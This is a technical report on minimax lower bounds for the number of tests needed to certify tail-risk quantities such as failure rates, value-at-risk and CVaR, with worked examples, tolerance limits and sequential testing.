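# Minimax lower bounds on the samples needed to certify tail risk

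## Tail risk, certificates and what a lower bound claims

Tail risk is the risk from a system's rarest and worst outcomes. A bank that loses little on most days and a fortune on a few can have an unremarkable average daily loss. Regulators, insurers and engineers therefore measure the tail separately, using quantities that depend only on the worst few per cent of outcomes, or on the worst one in a million. These quantities are hard to estimate from test results because tests seldom produce the outcomes that matter. A minimax lower bound is a theorem that gives a number of test results below which no possible method of analysis can guarantee that the tail is acceptable.

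### Exceedance probability, loss quantile and CVaR

Let L be the loss from one outcome, a random number that is larger when the outcome is worse. The exceedance probability of a fixed limit t is P(L > t). If a loss above t counts as a failure, this is the failure rate. The loss quantile at tail level α, called value-at-risk (VaR) in finance, is the smallest limit that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. VaR is therefore at most t exactly when P(L > t) is at most α, so a claim about a failure rate is also a claim about a quantile.

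Neither quantity depends on how bad the losses beyond the limit are. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) does: it is the average loss over the worst α fraction of outcomes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, introduced the term, together with a formula that yields CVaR without first finding VaR:

CVaR_α(L) = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)+] / α }

Here E is the average over all outcomes, and (L − t)+ is the overshoot above t, or zero if there is none. The formula works because raising t by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by P(L > t)/α times that amount. The two effects balance where P(L > t) equals α, which is at the VaR, and there the expression equals the VaR plus the average overshoot within the tail.

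A small table of losses makes this concrete.

| Loss | Probability | Probability of a larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0 |

The exceedance probability of the limit 50 is 0.01. At α = 0.05 the VaR is 10, since the loss exceeds 10 with probability 0.04 but exceeds any smaller non-negative limit with probability 0.10. The worst 5% of outcomes contains all the losses of 100 and 50, and enough of the losses of 10 to make up the remaining 0.01 of probability. CVaR is therefore (0.01 × 100 + 0.03 × 50 + 0.01 × 10) / 0.05 = 52. The formula gives the same value, since the expression in braces is 62 at t = 0, 52 at t = 10 and 60 at t = 50, and is linear between these points.

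That average included only part of the probability at the loss of 10, and this split is easy to get wrong. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn that CVaR is not in general the mean of the losses above VaR. In the table, the mean of the losses above VaR is 62.5, and the mean of the losses at or above VaR is 31. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, first define CVaR as the mean of the losses at or above VaR. That mean can be too low when the loss equal to VaR has positive probability, as the loss of 10 does here. They then work with the minimisation formula, which avoids this problem. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, proved the formula for every loss distribution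 with a finite mean. This generality matters for testing because any finite set of test results forms a discrete distribution, in which individual loss values have positive probability.

If the worst loss is 10,000 instead of 100, VaR at α = 0.05 is still 10, but CVaR rises from 52 to 2,032. Once α falls below the probability of the worst loss, VaR and CVaR both equal that loss, so at α = one in a million, the CVaR for the original table is 100.

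The opposite case, in which the worst loss is rarer than α, is the difficult one. Let the loss be B with probability p, where p is at most α, and zero otherwise. In *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, Mansouri (2026) uses the minimisation formula to show that the CVaR is then pB/α. At α = 0.000001, a change in p of half a millionth moves CVaR by half its range. CVaR is also the largest average that an adversary can produce by reweighting the outcomes, if no outcome's weight may grow by more than a factor of 1/α, so at this α a single outcome can count for up to a million times its original weight. The effective tail sample, which is the expected number of n tests that fall in the worst α fraction, is nα, so a million tests at this α give an effective tail sample of one.

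### Tail level and confidence

A complete claim about the tail contains two small probabilities, α and δ. In the claim "with 99% confidence, the loss exceeds t in at most one case in a million", α is one in a million and describes the system. The confidence, 1−δ, is 99% and describes the testing procedure. If the tester repeated the whole campaign many times on a system for which the claim is false, the procedure would wrongly certify it in at most 1% of the repetitions.

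The terms are easy to confuse. Sarykalin and colleagues follow the custom of finance and use "confidence level" for the position of the tail, so their 95% refers to the worst 5% of losses and does not depend on how much data was collected. Thoppe, Prashanth and Bhat (2023), in *Risk Estimation in a Markov Cost Process*, use "confidence level" the same way, and also use "confidence" for δ.

The two levels also have very different effects on the number of samples needed, and α accounts for nearly all of that number in the bounds that follow. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a lower bound that includes both, for an agent that applies CVaR at each of H successive steps and must find, with probability 1−δ, a course of action within ε of the best. For some instances, every such algorithm needs a number of trial runs of order A/(α^(H−1) ε²) × log(1/δ), where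 A is the number of available actions. The exponent H−1 is specific to the repeated-step setting, but the logarithmic dependence on δ is typical. Cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand doubles log(1/δ), while the same cut to α multiplies a bound proportional to 1/α by a hundred.

Papers also use different symbols. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses α for one minus the tail fraction, so α = 0 gives the plain mean. Machine learning papers often write the tail fraction itself as α, as in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020), or as τ, as in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023). The table shows how each convention writes the worst 5%, which is always α = 0.05 in this report.

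| Work | Notation for the worst 5% | Further trap |
|---|---|---|
| Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999 | β = 0.95 | α is the loss limit, here t |
| Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002 | α = 0.95 | |
| Sarykalin and colleagues | α = 0.95 | "confidence level" means the tail |
| Thoppe and colleagues | α = 0.95 | δ is the error probability, as here |
| *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* | α = 0.95 | |
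| *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* | α = 0.05 | |
| Mulumudi and colleagues | α = 0.05 | |
| *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* | τ = 0.05 | rewards, so the worst outcomes are the lowest |
| Mansouri | τ = 0.05, with the subscript 1−τ on CVaR | ε and δ are privacy parameters |

### Certificates

A certificate is an upper bound on a tail quantity, computed from test data by a fixed rule. The rule is valid over a class of distributions at confidence 1−δ if, for every distribution in the class, the bound lies at or above the true value with probability at least 1−δ. This probability is over the random draw of test data, with the system held fixed, so a valid certificate at 99% confidence does not mean that this particular system has a 99% chance of being safe.

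A certificate's usefulness depends on the class of loss distributions for which it is valid. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that if losses are normally distributed, VaR and CVaR each equal the mean plus a known multiple of the standard deviation. At a tail probability of one in a million, the multiples are about 4.75 and 4.95. A certificate that is valid just for normal losses therefore needs only good bounds on the mean and standard deviation, even if no tail event occurs in the tests. But for the loss table above, the same method gives a CVaR of about 30 at α = 0.05, even with the exact mean and standard deviation, when the true value is 52.

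A class can also be too wide. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (2020) shows that moving an arbitrarily small amount of probability far enough to the right pushes CVaR past any limit and hardly changes what a tester would see. A useful certificate for CVaR must therefore rest on some restriction on large losses, such as a known loss bound B. Mulumudi and colleagues instead assume a known ceiling on the average of L^(1+λ) for some positive λ, which allows arbitrarily large losses if they are rare enough.

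If losses lie between 0 and B, a rule that always returns B is valid at every confidence level and requires no tests. The question is therefore how many tests a rule needs to be valid and also approve a safe system most of the time.

Testers may want to certify that the loss exceeds t with probability at most α, certify that CVaR lies below a limit, or estimate CVaR to within ε in either direction. A bound for one of these tasks need not apply to another. Certifying that CVaR is below t also certifies that the loss exceeds t with probability at most α, because CVaR is never smaller than VaR. The converse is false. In the loss table, the loss exceeds 10 in only 4% of cases, but the CVaR at 5% is 52. An estimate also yields a certificate, since adding ε to it gives an upper bound at most 2ε above the true CVaR. Estimation therefore requires at least as many tests as certification with that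 much slack. But a lower bound for estimation does not show whether certification needs fewer tests.

Much of the published theory concerns another problem, how to choose a decision or policy with low CVaR. Its bounds cover the search for a good decision as well as the measurement of the tail, so they do not directly give the number of tests needed for a single finished system.

### What "minimax" quantifies over

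Thoppe and colleagues consider the probability that a method's estimate misses the true risk by ε or more. A method's worst case is the distribution in the class that makes this probability largest, and the minimax value is the smallest worst-case probability over all methods. A lower bound on the minimax value means that every method has at least that probability of missing by ε or more on at least one distribution in the class.

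In a minimax lower bound, the method is chosen first, and the bad distribution may depend on it. No single distribution could defeat all methods, since a rule that ignores the data and prints the right answer for that distribution needs no samples. The CVaR theorem in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* has this form. For any algorithm, there exist a distribution and a loss function with values between 0 and B such that, with at most c × B²/(αε²) samples, the expected CVaR of the algorithm's choice is more than ε above the best attainable. The theorem doesn't specify the constant c, so it shows how the bound grows (it doubles when α is halved and quadruples when ε is halved) but doesn't give a sample count. Proofs of such theorems commonly use two distributions that are hard to distinguish from the data but have different tail risks.

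An upper bound, by contrast, gives a number of samples with which one particular method succeeds. Mulumudi and colleagues prove both kinds of bound. One theorem limits the error of the minimisation formula applied directly to the sample, and another limits what any learning algorithm can achieve. A high lower bound shows that the problem itself requires many samples, whereas a high upper bound may only mean that the method is poor or the proof is loose.

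When the upper and lower bounds nearly meet, they nearly determine how many samples are needed. This happens in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025), where the lower bound grows as the tail fraction shrinks and returns to the ordinary rate for averages when the fraction is large. Several lower bounds can also hold at once. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives a bound proportional to the inverse square of the tail fraction, alongside an older bound that grows more slowly as the fraction shrinks but faster with the planning horizon. Every method is subject to the larger bound, and which bound is larger depends on the problem.

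The worst distribution in a class may be very different from the system being tested, and an estimator can do much better than the minimax rate on an easy case. This helps certification less than it might seem to, because a harmless system produces test results that a slightly harmful one would often produce as well, and the certificate has to be valid for both. Even a perfect system therefore needs enough tests to rule out the possibility that it is slightly imperfect.

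The theorem covers every method that works from the stated data, so a cleverer analysis cannot get around it. A proposal to certify a risk of one in a million from a few thousand tests may still be sound, but only if it changes a premise by admitting fewer distributions, using other information, or promising something weaker. The change can be easy to miss. An algorithm by Tamkin and colleagues for repeated choice among uncertain rewards appears to match the lower bound in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, but its proof requires continuous reward distributions. Its guarantee therefore does not apply to the hard cases behind the bound, where every reward is 0 or 1.

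From here on, unless stated otherwise, we assume that the n test results are independent draws from the same distribution of situations that the system will meet in deployment, and that every loss is recorded correctly. We also assume that the method sees only the losses and has no knowledge of the system's internals that would rule out some failures in advance. Independence, matching conditions and perfect grading mostly make the tester's job easier, and real test campaigns that fall short of them usually need more data. Having no knowledge of the internals makes the job harder, as does having to test situations at their natural frequency. A tester who understands the mechanism, or who can choose which situations to test, may need fewer tests.

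## Certifying a failure rate or a loss quantile

Suppose a tester counts every loss above a fixed limit t as a failure and wants to certify that the failure rate is at most α. The best possible result is that the system passes all n tests. The simplest lower bound in the subject is the number of tests needed to certify the rate even in this case, and its proof works for quantiles with small changes.

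### How many tests the system must pass

If the true failure rate is p, the system passes one test with probability 1−p and n independent tests with probability (1−p)^n. Consider a system whose p is slightly above α. The claim is false for this system, so a valid method may certify it with probability at most δ. But a method that certifies after every clean test will certify this system with probability at least (1−p)^n, so (1−p)^n cannot exceed δ. This has to hold for every p above α, however close, which leaves

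(1−α)^n ≤ δ, and therefore n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1−α)).

When α is small, −ln(1−α) is almost equal to α, so the required number of tests is about ln(1/δ)/α. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or 3.00. The condition is also sufficient, because a system with a failure rate further above α passes all n tests even less often. The table therefore gives exact minimums.

| Tail level α | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
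|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.000001 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

The factor 1/α comes from a two-point argument, a proof that here compares a flawless system with one that fails slightly more often than α. Tests can distinguish the two only if the worse system fails at least once, and in n tests it fails about nα times on average. If nα is 1, the worse system passes every test 37% of the time. That probability falls to 5% only when nα, the effective tail sample, reaches 3.

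Engineers who assess safety-critical software use the same numbers. For a failure probability of 10^−x per demand, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives 3 × 10^x failure-free demands at 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10^x at 99%. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) notes that engineers tested the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor with on the order of 46,000 demands, which would be enough for 99% confidence in a failure probability of 10^−4. The test demands were not statistically representative of those in operation, so the count could not support the claim directly. The experts who weighed all the evidence accepted a failure probability of 10^−3 instead of the 10^−4 originally required.

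Recording the size of each loss, rather than only whether it exceeds the limit t, does not by itself reduce the number of tests needed, because the two-point argument applies to such data too. For any system that never fails, we can construct a second one that behaves identically except that, in a random fraction p of cases, it produces a loss above t. With probability (1−p)^n, the n tests include none of these cases, and the recorded losses then have exactly the same distribution as the first system's. Even if every recorded loss is far below t, the tester therefore needs just as many tests unless they can rule out the second system on other grounds.

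Such systems exist in ordinary engineering. Ladkin and Littlewood describe critical software with a maintenance mode in which it routinely fails at its critical function. A specific combination of inputs switches this mode on, and they warn that past operating records may not contain that combination. Even if the records do reflect future use, the software matches the second system in the proof if it meets the combination in slightly more than α of its uses and works perfectly otherwise.

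A method could also randomize, certifying with probability q after n tests without a failure. Validity then requires q(1−α)^n ≤ δ. Even with no tests, a method that certified 5% of systems at random would be valid at 95% confidence. If the method is to certify a flawless system 90% of the time, the multiplier falls from ln 20 = 3.00 to ln 18 = 2.89. For a failure rate of one in a million, this saves about 105,000 of three million tests, but the method fails to certify one flawless system in ten.

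Dividing the tests into smaller units does not shorten the testing either. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a control system that processes ten inputs a second and has an allowed failure probability of 10^−9 per ten-hour mission. Each mission contains 360,000 inputs, so the allowed failure rate per input is 2.78 × 10^−15. For 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3 billion missions without a failure, or about 10^15 inputs without one. Either test takes about 30 billion hours at normal operating speed.

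### When some tests fail

A tester can allow for failures by choosing a number c in advance and certifying if at most c tests fail. The plan is valid if a system with failure rate α would produce c or fewer failures with probability at most δ. For small α, the number of failures closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = nα, so the conditions for c = 0, 1 and 2 at 95% confidence are

e^(−m) ≤ 0.05, e^(−m)(1 + m) ≤ 0.05, e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2) ≤ 0.05.

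The smallest solutions are m = 3.00, 4.74 and 6.30. For a limit of one in a million, a tester who allows one failure needs 4.74 million tests, and one who allows two needs 6.30 million. The observed failure rate must still be well below the limit, though the gap narrows as the number of tests grows. One failure in 4.74/α tests is an observed rate of 0.21α. A plan with c = 10 requires 16.96/α tests, and ten failures in that many tests is a rate of 0.59α.

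Choosing c after seeing the results breaks the guarantee. Suppose a tester plans a test of 3.00/α samples with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and continues to 4.74/α samples, hoping to see no more. A system with failure rate α passes at the first stage with probability 5% and at the second with a further 2.6%, so the error probability is 7.6%. A third chance at 6.30/α raises it to 9.4%. A valid plan with several stages must divide δ among them.

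In practice a failure usually leads to a repair. Littlewood recommends treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free tests since the last repair, because a bad repair can make the system worse by any amount. But if repairs are ineffective and the failure rate stays at α, a tester who starts again after every failure will eventually certify the program, because each attempt succeeds with probability 5%.

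The same calculation can start from the data. After k failures in n tests, the tester finds the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability δ. At any higher rate, k or fewer failures would have probability less than δ, so p is a valid upper limit. It is the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. If k = 0, p solves (1−p)^n = δ, which gives a limit of 1 − δ^(1/n), or about ln(1/δ)/n.

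With no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, which doctors know as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, attribute the formula to Hanley and recommend it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations without any deaths or complications. They restrict it to n above 30. For 30 operations without a complication, the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%; for 100 operations, the figures are 2.95% and 3%. Software that reports a two-sided 95% interval may give a higher limit, since a Clopper–Pearson interval allows a 2.5% error probability on each side, which puts its upper end at about 3.69/n when there are no failures.

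*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule of three can mislead when several limits are combined, because the pessimism compounds beyond the stated 5% level. Suppose a system has ten components, each with a clean record of n tests. Adding the ten limits gives a bound of 30/n on the sum of the failure rates. But if the tests are independent and the true sum is s, all ten records are clean with probability at most e^(−ns), so the tester can certify that the sum is at most 3/n, a tenth of the bound obtained by adding the limits.

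Even specialists sometimes treat the confidence level as the probability that the system meets its requirement. Ladkin and Littlewood, for example, explain 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software does so. Such a probability requires a prior distribution for the failure rate, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that different noninformative priors can lead to conflicting advice.

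### Using the largest observed loss as the limit

So far the tester has chosen the limit t before the tests. Often nobody knows a suitable limit in advance, and the tester wants to use the data to find one that the loss will exceed with probability at most α. Such a limit is an upper bound on the VaR, and the simplest candidate is the largest loss in the sample.

The largest observed loss is too low as an upper bound on the VaR only if all n losses fall below the VaR. By the definition of VaR, each loss does so with probability at most 1−α, so the bound is wrong with probability at most (1−α)^n. This is the clean-test expression, so 59 tests again suffice for α = 0.05 at 95% confidence. Choosing the limit after seeing the data therefore requires no extra tests, provided the tester chooses the largest observed loss.

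Samuel Wilks developed this approach in the 1940s for tolerance limits, which enclose a stated proportion of a population with stated confidence. According to *Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes*, his equation gives the sample size at which the extremes of the sample enclose the desired proportion of any continuous population. For an upper limit alone, *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* gives the confidence as 1 − γ^N, where N is the sample size and γ is the fraction of the population below the limit, here 1−α. The upper limit remains valid for distributions that are not continuous, because ties can only make the largest loss more likely to reach the VaR.

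The method is popular in the nuclear industry, where analysts simulate an accident many times with randomly drawn inputs and use the largest result as the bound. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, report that 59 runs can be enough to bound the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, but that the bound tends to be substantially too high. Some excess is unavoidable, because a bound that was usually close to the 95th percentile would often fall below it. On average, 1/60 of a continuous distribution lies above the largest of 59 draws, so the bound is typically near the 98th percentile.

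More runs allow a tighter bound. The second-largest of 93 results and the third-largest of 124 are also valid bounds for α = 0.05 at 95% confidence, and on average 2.1% and 2.4% of the distribution, respectively, lies above them. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* discusses when analysts might need these higher-rank estimates.

Murphy (1948), in *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits*, gives the general equation for such limits and plots its solutions for samples of up to 500. In the notation used here, the m-th largest of n losses is a valid bound when

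I_(1−α)(n−m+1, m) ≤ δ,

where I is the incomplete beta function, a standard function available in most statistical software. For m = 1 the left-hand side is (1−α)^n. For larger m it equals the probability that a system with failure rate α fails at most m−1 times in n tests. Wilks limits and Clopper–Pearson limits are therefore the same calculation. The m-th largest loss falls below the VaR precisely when at most m−1 of the losses reach the VaR, so bounding a quantile amounts to counting failures at a limit that the tester does not know.

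### Too few tests for any quantile bound

With fewer than 59 tests at α = 0.05, the largest observed loss is not a valid bound at 95% confidence. Neither adding a margin to the largest loss nor fitting a curve to the upper part of the data can give a useful bound most of the time if the method has to be valid for every distribution of losses up to B.

To see why, let U be the upper bound that a method computes from n losses. For any system, even one whose loss is always zero, let q be the probability that the method returns a U below B. Now consider an altered system that has loss B with probability p, slightly above α, and otherwise behaves like the original. Its loss exceeds every limit below B with probability greater than α, so its VaR is B and every U below B is wrong.

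A valid method may make this mistake with probability at most δ. But with probability (1−p)^n the tests include none of the altered cases, and the method then faces the same data distribution as before. It therefore returns a U below B for the altered system with probability at least q(1−p)^n. This product can be no larger than δ, and letting p approach α gives

q ≤ δ / (1−α)^n.

For α = 0.000001, δ = 0.05 and one million tests, (1−α)^n is 0.368 and q is at most 0.136, so the method must return the largest possible loss at least 86% of the time, whatever the system. With two million tests, it must still do so at least 63% of the time. This minimum reaches zero at 2,995,731 tests, the same number at which the sample maximum becomes valid.

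The 86% lower bound cannot be raised, because a randomized rule attains it. If the tester returns the largest observed loss with probability 0.136 and B otherwise, the error probability is at most 0.136 × 0.368, or about 0.05. A deterministic rule does worse on a system whose loss is always zero. Every campaign produces the same million zeros, so the rule must always give the same answer, and that answer has to be B.

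If no largest loss is known, the same argument works with any large number in place of B, so a valid method must return infinity at least 86% of the time. A curve fitted to the tail may still give a sensible bound for many systems, but the bound's validity depends on assuming that the tail follows the curve, which excludes the altered system. The CVaR bounds start from the same alteration, but they depend on the size of B as well as its probability.

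### Whether a good system passes

The sample sizes given so far limit the risk of certifying a bad system. Butler and Finelli distinguish this error from rejecting a good system, and note that the shortest test plans perform badly on both. The minimal clean test controls the first error by construction, but controls the second only for systems that are far better than required.

A system whose true failure rate is α/2, half the limit, passes the minimal clean test with probability (1−α/2)^n. Since (1−α)^n is 0.05, this is very nearly the square root of 0.05, or 22%. A system with failure rate α/10 passes 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a system must fail about 58 times less often than the limit allows. If the limit is one in a million, that is about one failure in 58 million cases.

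Allowing some failures improves the odds but requires more tests. The table shows plans for α = 0.000001 at 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Tests | Pass probability at true rate α/2 | Pass probability at true rate α/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74 million | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30 million | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10.5 million | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 77% | over 99% |
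| 22 | 31.4 million | 95% | over 99% |

Reliably certifying the system with failure rate α/2 thus takes about ten times the minimum number of tests. For a fixed number of independent pass-or-fail tests, no other valid rule does appreciably better, because the number of failures contains all the information the tests give about the failure rate. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, the basic theorem on the best test between two hypotheses, shows that a cut-off on this number is optimal, apart from a small gain from randomising at the cut-off.

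The minimal clean test is therefore reasonable for a developer who believes the system is nearly flawless. If the system is only moderately better than the limit, most campaigns will fail. Developers usually respond to a failed campaign by trying again, which raises the error probability unless the plan allows for repeated attempts.

### Stopping early

In a fixed plan, the tester runs all n tests even if the answer is clear much earlier. In sequential testing, the tester checks the results after each test and stops once they are decisive, which can greatly reduce the number of tests for a bad system. If the limit is one failure in a million cases and the system fails once in a thousand, the first failure comes after about a thousand tests on average, and a tester who requires zero failures can stop there.

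Sequential testing does not reduce the average number of tests needed to certify a flawless system. Suppose a sequential method always certifies such a system after N clean tests, where N may be random. A system with failure rate α has probability (1−α)^N of passing all N tests and being certified, so validity requires the average of (1−α)^N to be at most δ. Because this function is convex in N, its average is at least its value at the average N. The average N must therefore satisfy the same inequality as a fixed n. For a failure rate of one in a million and 95% confidence, the average is at least about 2,995,731 tests.

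Sequential testing does help with the harder task of telling a failure rate of α/2 from one of α. Abraham Wald, who founded sequential analysis in the 1940s, showed how to bound the average number of tests. Give each result a score, the logarithm of its probability under the rate α/2 divided by its probability under the rate α. A failure is half as likely under the lower rate, so it scores −ln 2, or −0.69. A pass is very slightly more likely under the lower rate, and scores about α/2. If the true rate is α/2, the average score per test is about

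α/2 − (α/2) × 0.693 = 0.153α.

Now suppose the method certifies the better system with probability 95% and the worse one with probability 5%. Consider the campaigns on the better system that end in certification. Over these, the average of e^(−total score) is the ratio of the two certification probabilities, 0.05/0.95. By the convexity of the exponential, the average total score is then at least ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. The same reasoning for campaigns that end in refusal gives an average of at least −2.94. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives an overall average of at least

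0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65.

By Wald's identity, the average total score equals the average number of tests times the average score per test, even when the stopping time depends on the results. The average number of tests is therefore at least 2.65/(0.153α), or about 17/α. If the true rate is α, the corresponding calculation gives about 14/α.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test comes close to both figures. The tester keeps a running total of the scores, certifies the system if the total rises to about 2.94, and refuses if it falls to about −2.94. When α is one in a million, this takes about 17 million tests on average for the better system, compared with 31.4 million in the fixed plan. The saving is smaller for a system whose failure rate is between the two rates. At a true rate of about 0.72α, the total does not rise or fall on average, and the tester needs about 25/α tests on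 average.

The factor 1/α remains because each pass adds only about α/2 to the total. Even with no failures, reaching 2.94 takes about 5.9/α passes. Failures are far more informative, but only about a fraction α of tests fail.

Certifying a system takes more tests the closer its true failure rate is to the limit α. With 5% error probabilities, distinguishing a true rate of α/10 from α takes at least about 4/α tests on average. For a true rate of 0.9α, the lower bound is about 512/α, so if the limit is one in a million, reliably certifying a system whose failure rate is 10% below it takes more than 500 million tests on average.

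## Certifying CVaR when losses are bounded

Certifying CVaR, unlike certifying a failure rate, requires some limit on the size of losses that never occurred in the tests. The simplest limit is a known maximum B, with every loss between 0 and B.

When losses are bounded by B, some of the hardest systems to assess usually lose nothing and occasionally lose B. If such a system's failure rate p is at most α, its CVaR is pB/α. To measure CVaR at α = one in a million, a tester must therefore distinguish between failure rates below one in a million.

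### Telling two faulty systems apart

The clean-test bound came from comparing a flawless system with a slightly faulty one. For estimation, it is more useful to compare two faulty systems whose CVaRs differ by 2ε. If a method could estimate either system's CVaR with error below ε, a tester could identify the system by checking which of the two values was closer to the estimate. So if n test results are too few to tell the two systems apart reliably, they are also too few to estimate CVaR reliably with error below ε. This is known as Le Cam's two-point argument.

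The next step is to measure how easily test results separate two distributions P and Q. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

which is the average of the log-ratio of the two probabilities when the outcomes x come from P. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to distinguish. The average score of 0.153α per test in Wald's sequential test, for example, is the divergence between failure rates of α/2 and α.

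Divergence adds up over independent tests, so n tests have n times the divergence of one. Whatever rule the tester uses to choose between P and Q, the larger of its two error probabilities is at least

¼ exp( −n KL(P, Q) ).

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* uses the same inequality in its lower bound. If the total divergence is 1, the tester is wrong at least 9% of the time for one of the two systems. Both error probabilities can be 5% or lower only if the total divergence is at least ln 5, about 1.6.

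For systems that either fail or do not, a short calculation limits the divergence. Let the failure rates be p and p + a. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) adds the divergences in the two directions and finds

KL(p+a, p) + KL(p, p+a) = a ln(1 + a/p) + a ln(1 + a/(1−p−a)) ≤ a² / ( p(1−p−a) ).

The inequality follows from ln(1+x) ≤ x. Because p is in the denominator, a change of a given size is much easier to detect when failures are rare. An increase of 0.01 in the failure rate is hard to notice if the rate was 0.5, but obvious if it was 0.0001.

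### How many samples an estimate needs

We now compare a system that fails with probability α/2 with one that fails with probability α/2 + c√(α/n), where c is a constant. Each failure causes a loss of B. The first system's CVaR is B/2, and the second's is larger by cB/√(nα).

With p = α/2 and a = c√(α/n), the inequality limits the sum of the two divergences to 2c²/n per test, apart from a factor of at most 1/(1−α), which is close to 1 for small α. The smaller divergence is at most half the sum, c²/n, so it totals at most c² over n tests, however large n is and however small α is. With c = 1, every method misses the CVaR of one of these systems by at least half the gap, B/(2√(nα)), in at least 9% of campaigns.

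To turn this into a sample size, let ε be half the gap, so that c² = 4nαε²/B². A method that misses by ε or more with probability at most δ needs ¼exp(−c²) ≤ δ, and therefore

n ≥ B² ln(1/(4δ)) / (4αε²).

This holds for ε up to B/4, which keeps both failure rates at or below α. Certifying an ordinary average of losses between 0 and B takes on the order of B²/ε² tests, so certifying the tail takes about 1/α times as many.

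The factor is 1/α rather than 1/α² because the number of failures varies less from one campaign to the next when failures are rare. CVaR multiplies any error in the failure rate by B/α, and sample sizes usually grow with the square of the accuracy required, which alone would give 1/α². But the variance of the number of failures is about np, and p is at most α in this comparison, which cancels one factor of 1/α.

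Suppose α is one in a million and the tester runs 100 million tests. A system with a CVaR of 0.5B fails 50 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, and one with a CVaR of 0.6B fails 60 times on average. A tester who sees 55 failures in 100 million tests has little basis for choosing between them.

Mansouri uses this pair of failure rates to prove that the worst-case error of any estimate is at least of order B/√(nα). When nα is about 1 or less, he instead compares the rates α/2 and α, whose CVaRs are B/2 and B. In a million tests with α = one in a million, systems with these rates fail 0.5 times and once on average. The distributions of their failure counts overlap so much that, for one of the two systems, any method's estimate is off by at least B/4 with probability at least 38%.

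The average loss within the tail is hard to estimate. As he also points out, the difficulty is not in locating the tail. Both systems have a VaR of zero whenever their failure rates are at most α, and telling the tester this would not help.

### The effective tail sample and the usual estimator

The lower bound would be of limited interest if every known method needed far more data. In fact the most obvious estimator has the same rate. It calculates the CVaR of the test results themselves, by averaging the worst nα of the n losses (with a fractional weight if nα is not a whole number). Mansouri shows that its error is at most CB√(u/(nα)) with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−u), for every u of at least 1 and a constant C that he does not specify. Solving for n gives a sufficient number of tests of order

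B² ln(4/δ) / (αε²).

He credits earlier inequalities of this type to Brown in 2007, and a sharper version to Thomas and Learned-Miller in 2019.

The proof starts from the minimisation formula, CVaR = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)+]/α }. At the best t, the average overshoot E[(L − t)+] equals α(CVaR − t), which is at most αB. Since no overshoot exceeds B, the variance of the overshoot is at most B times its average, or αB². The sample average of n overshoots is therefore typically off by about B√(α/n). The formula divides this average by α, so the error becomes about B/√(nα). The full proof needs a version of this estimate that holds for every t at once, because the best t for the sample differs from the best t for the true distribution.

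In both bounds, n appears only in the product nα, the effective tail sample. The average of m losses between 0 and B has an error of order B/√m, and CVaR estimated from n tests has an error of order B/√(nα). At α = one in a million, a tester can estimate CVaR from 100 million tests about as accurately as a mean loss from 100 tests. A single result can move the CVaR estimate by as much as B/(nα). After ten million tests at the same α, one additional failure can raise the estimate by B/10.

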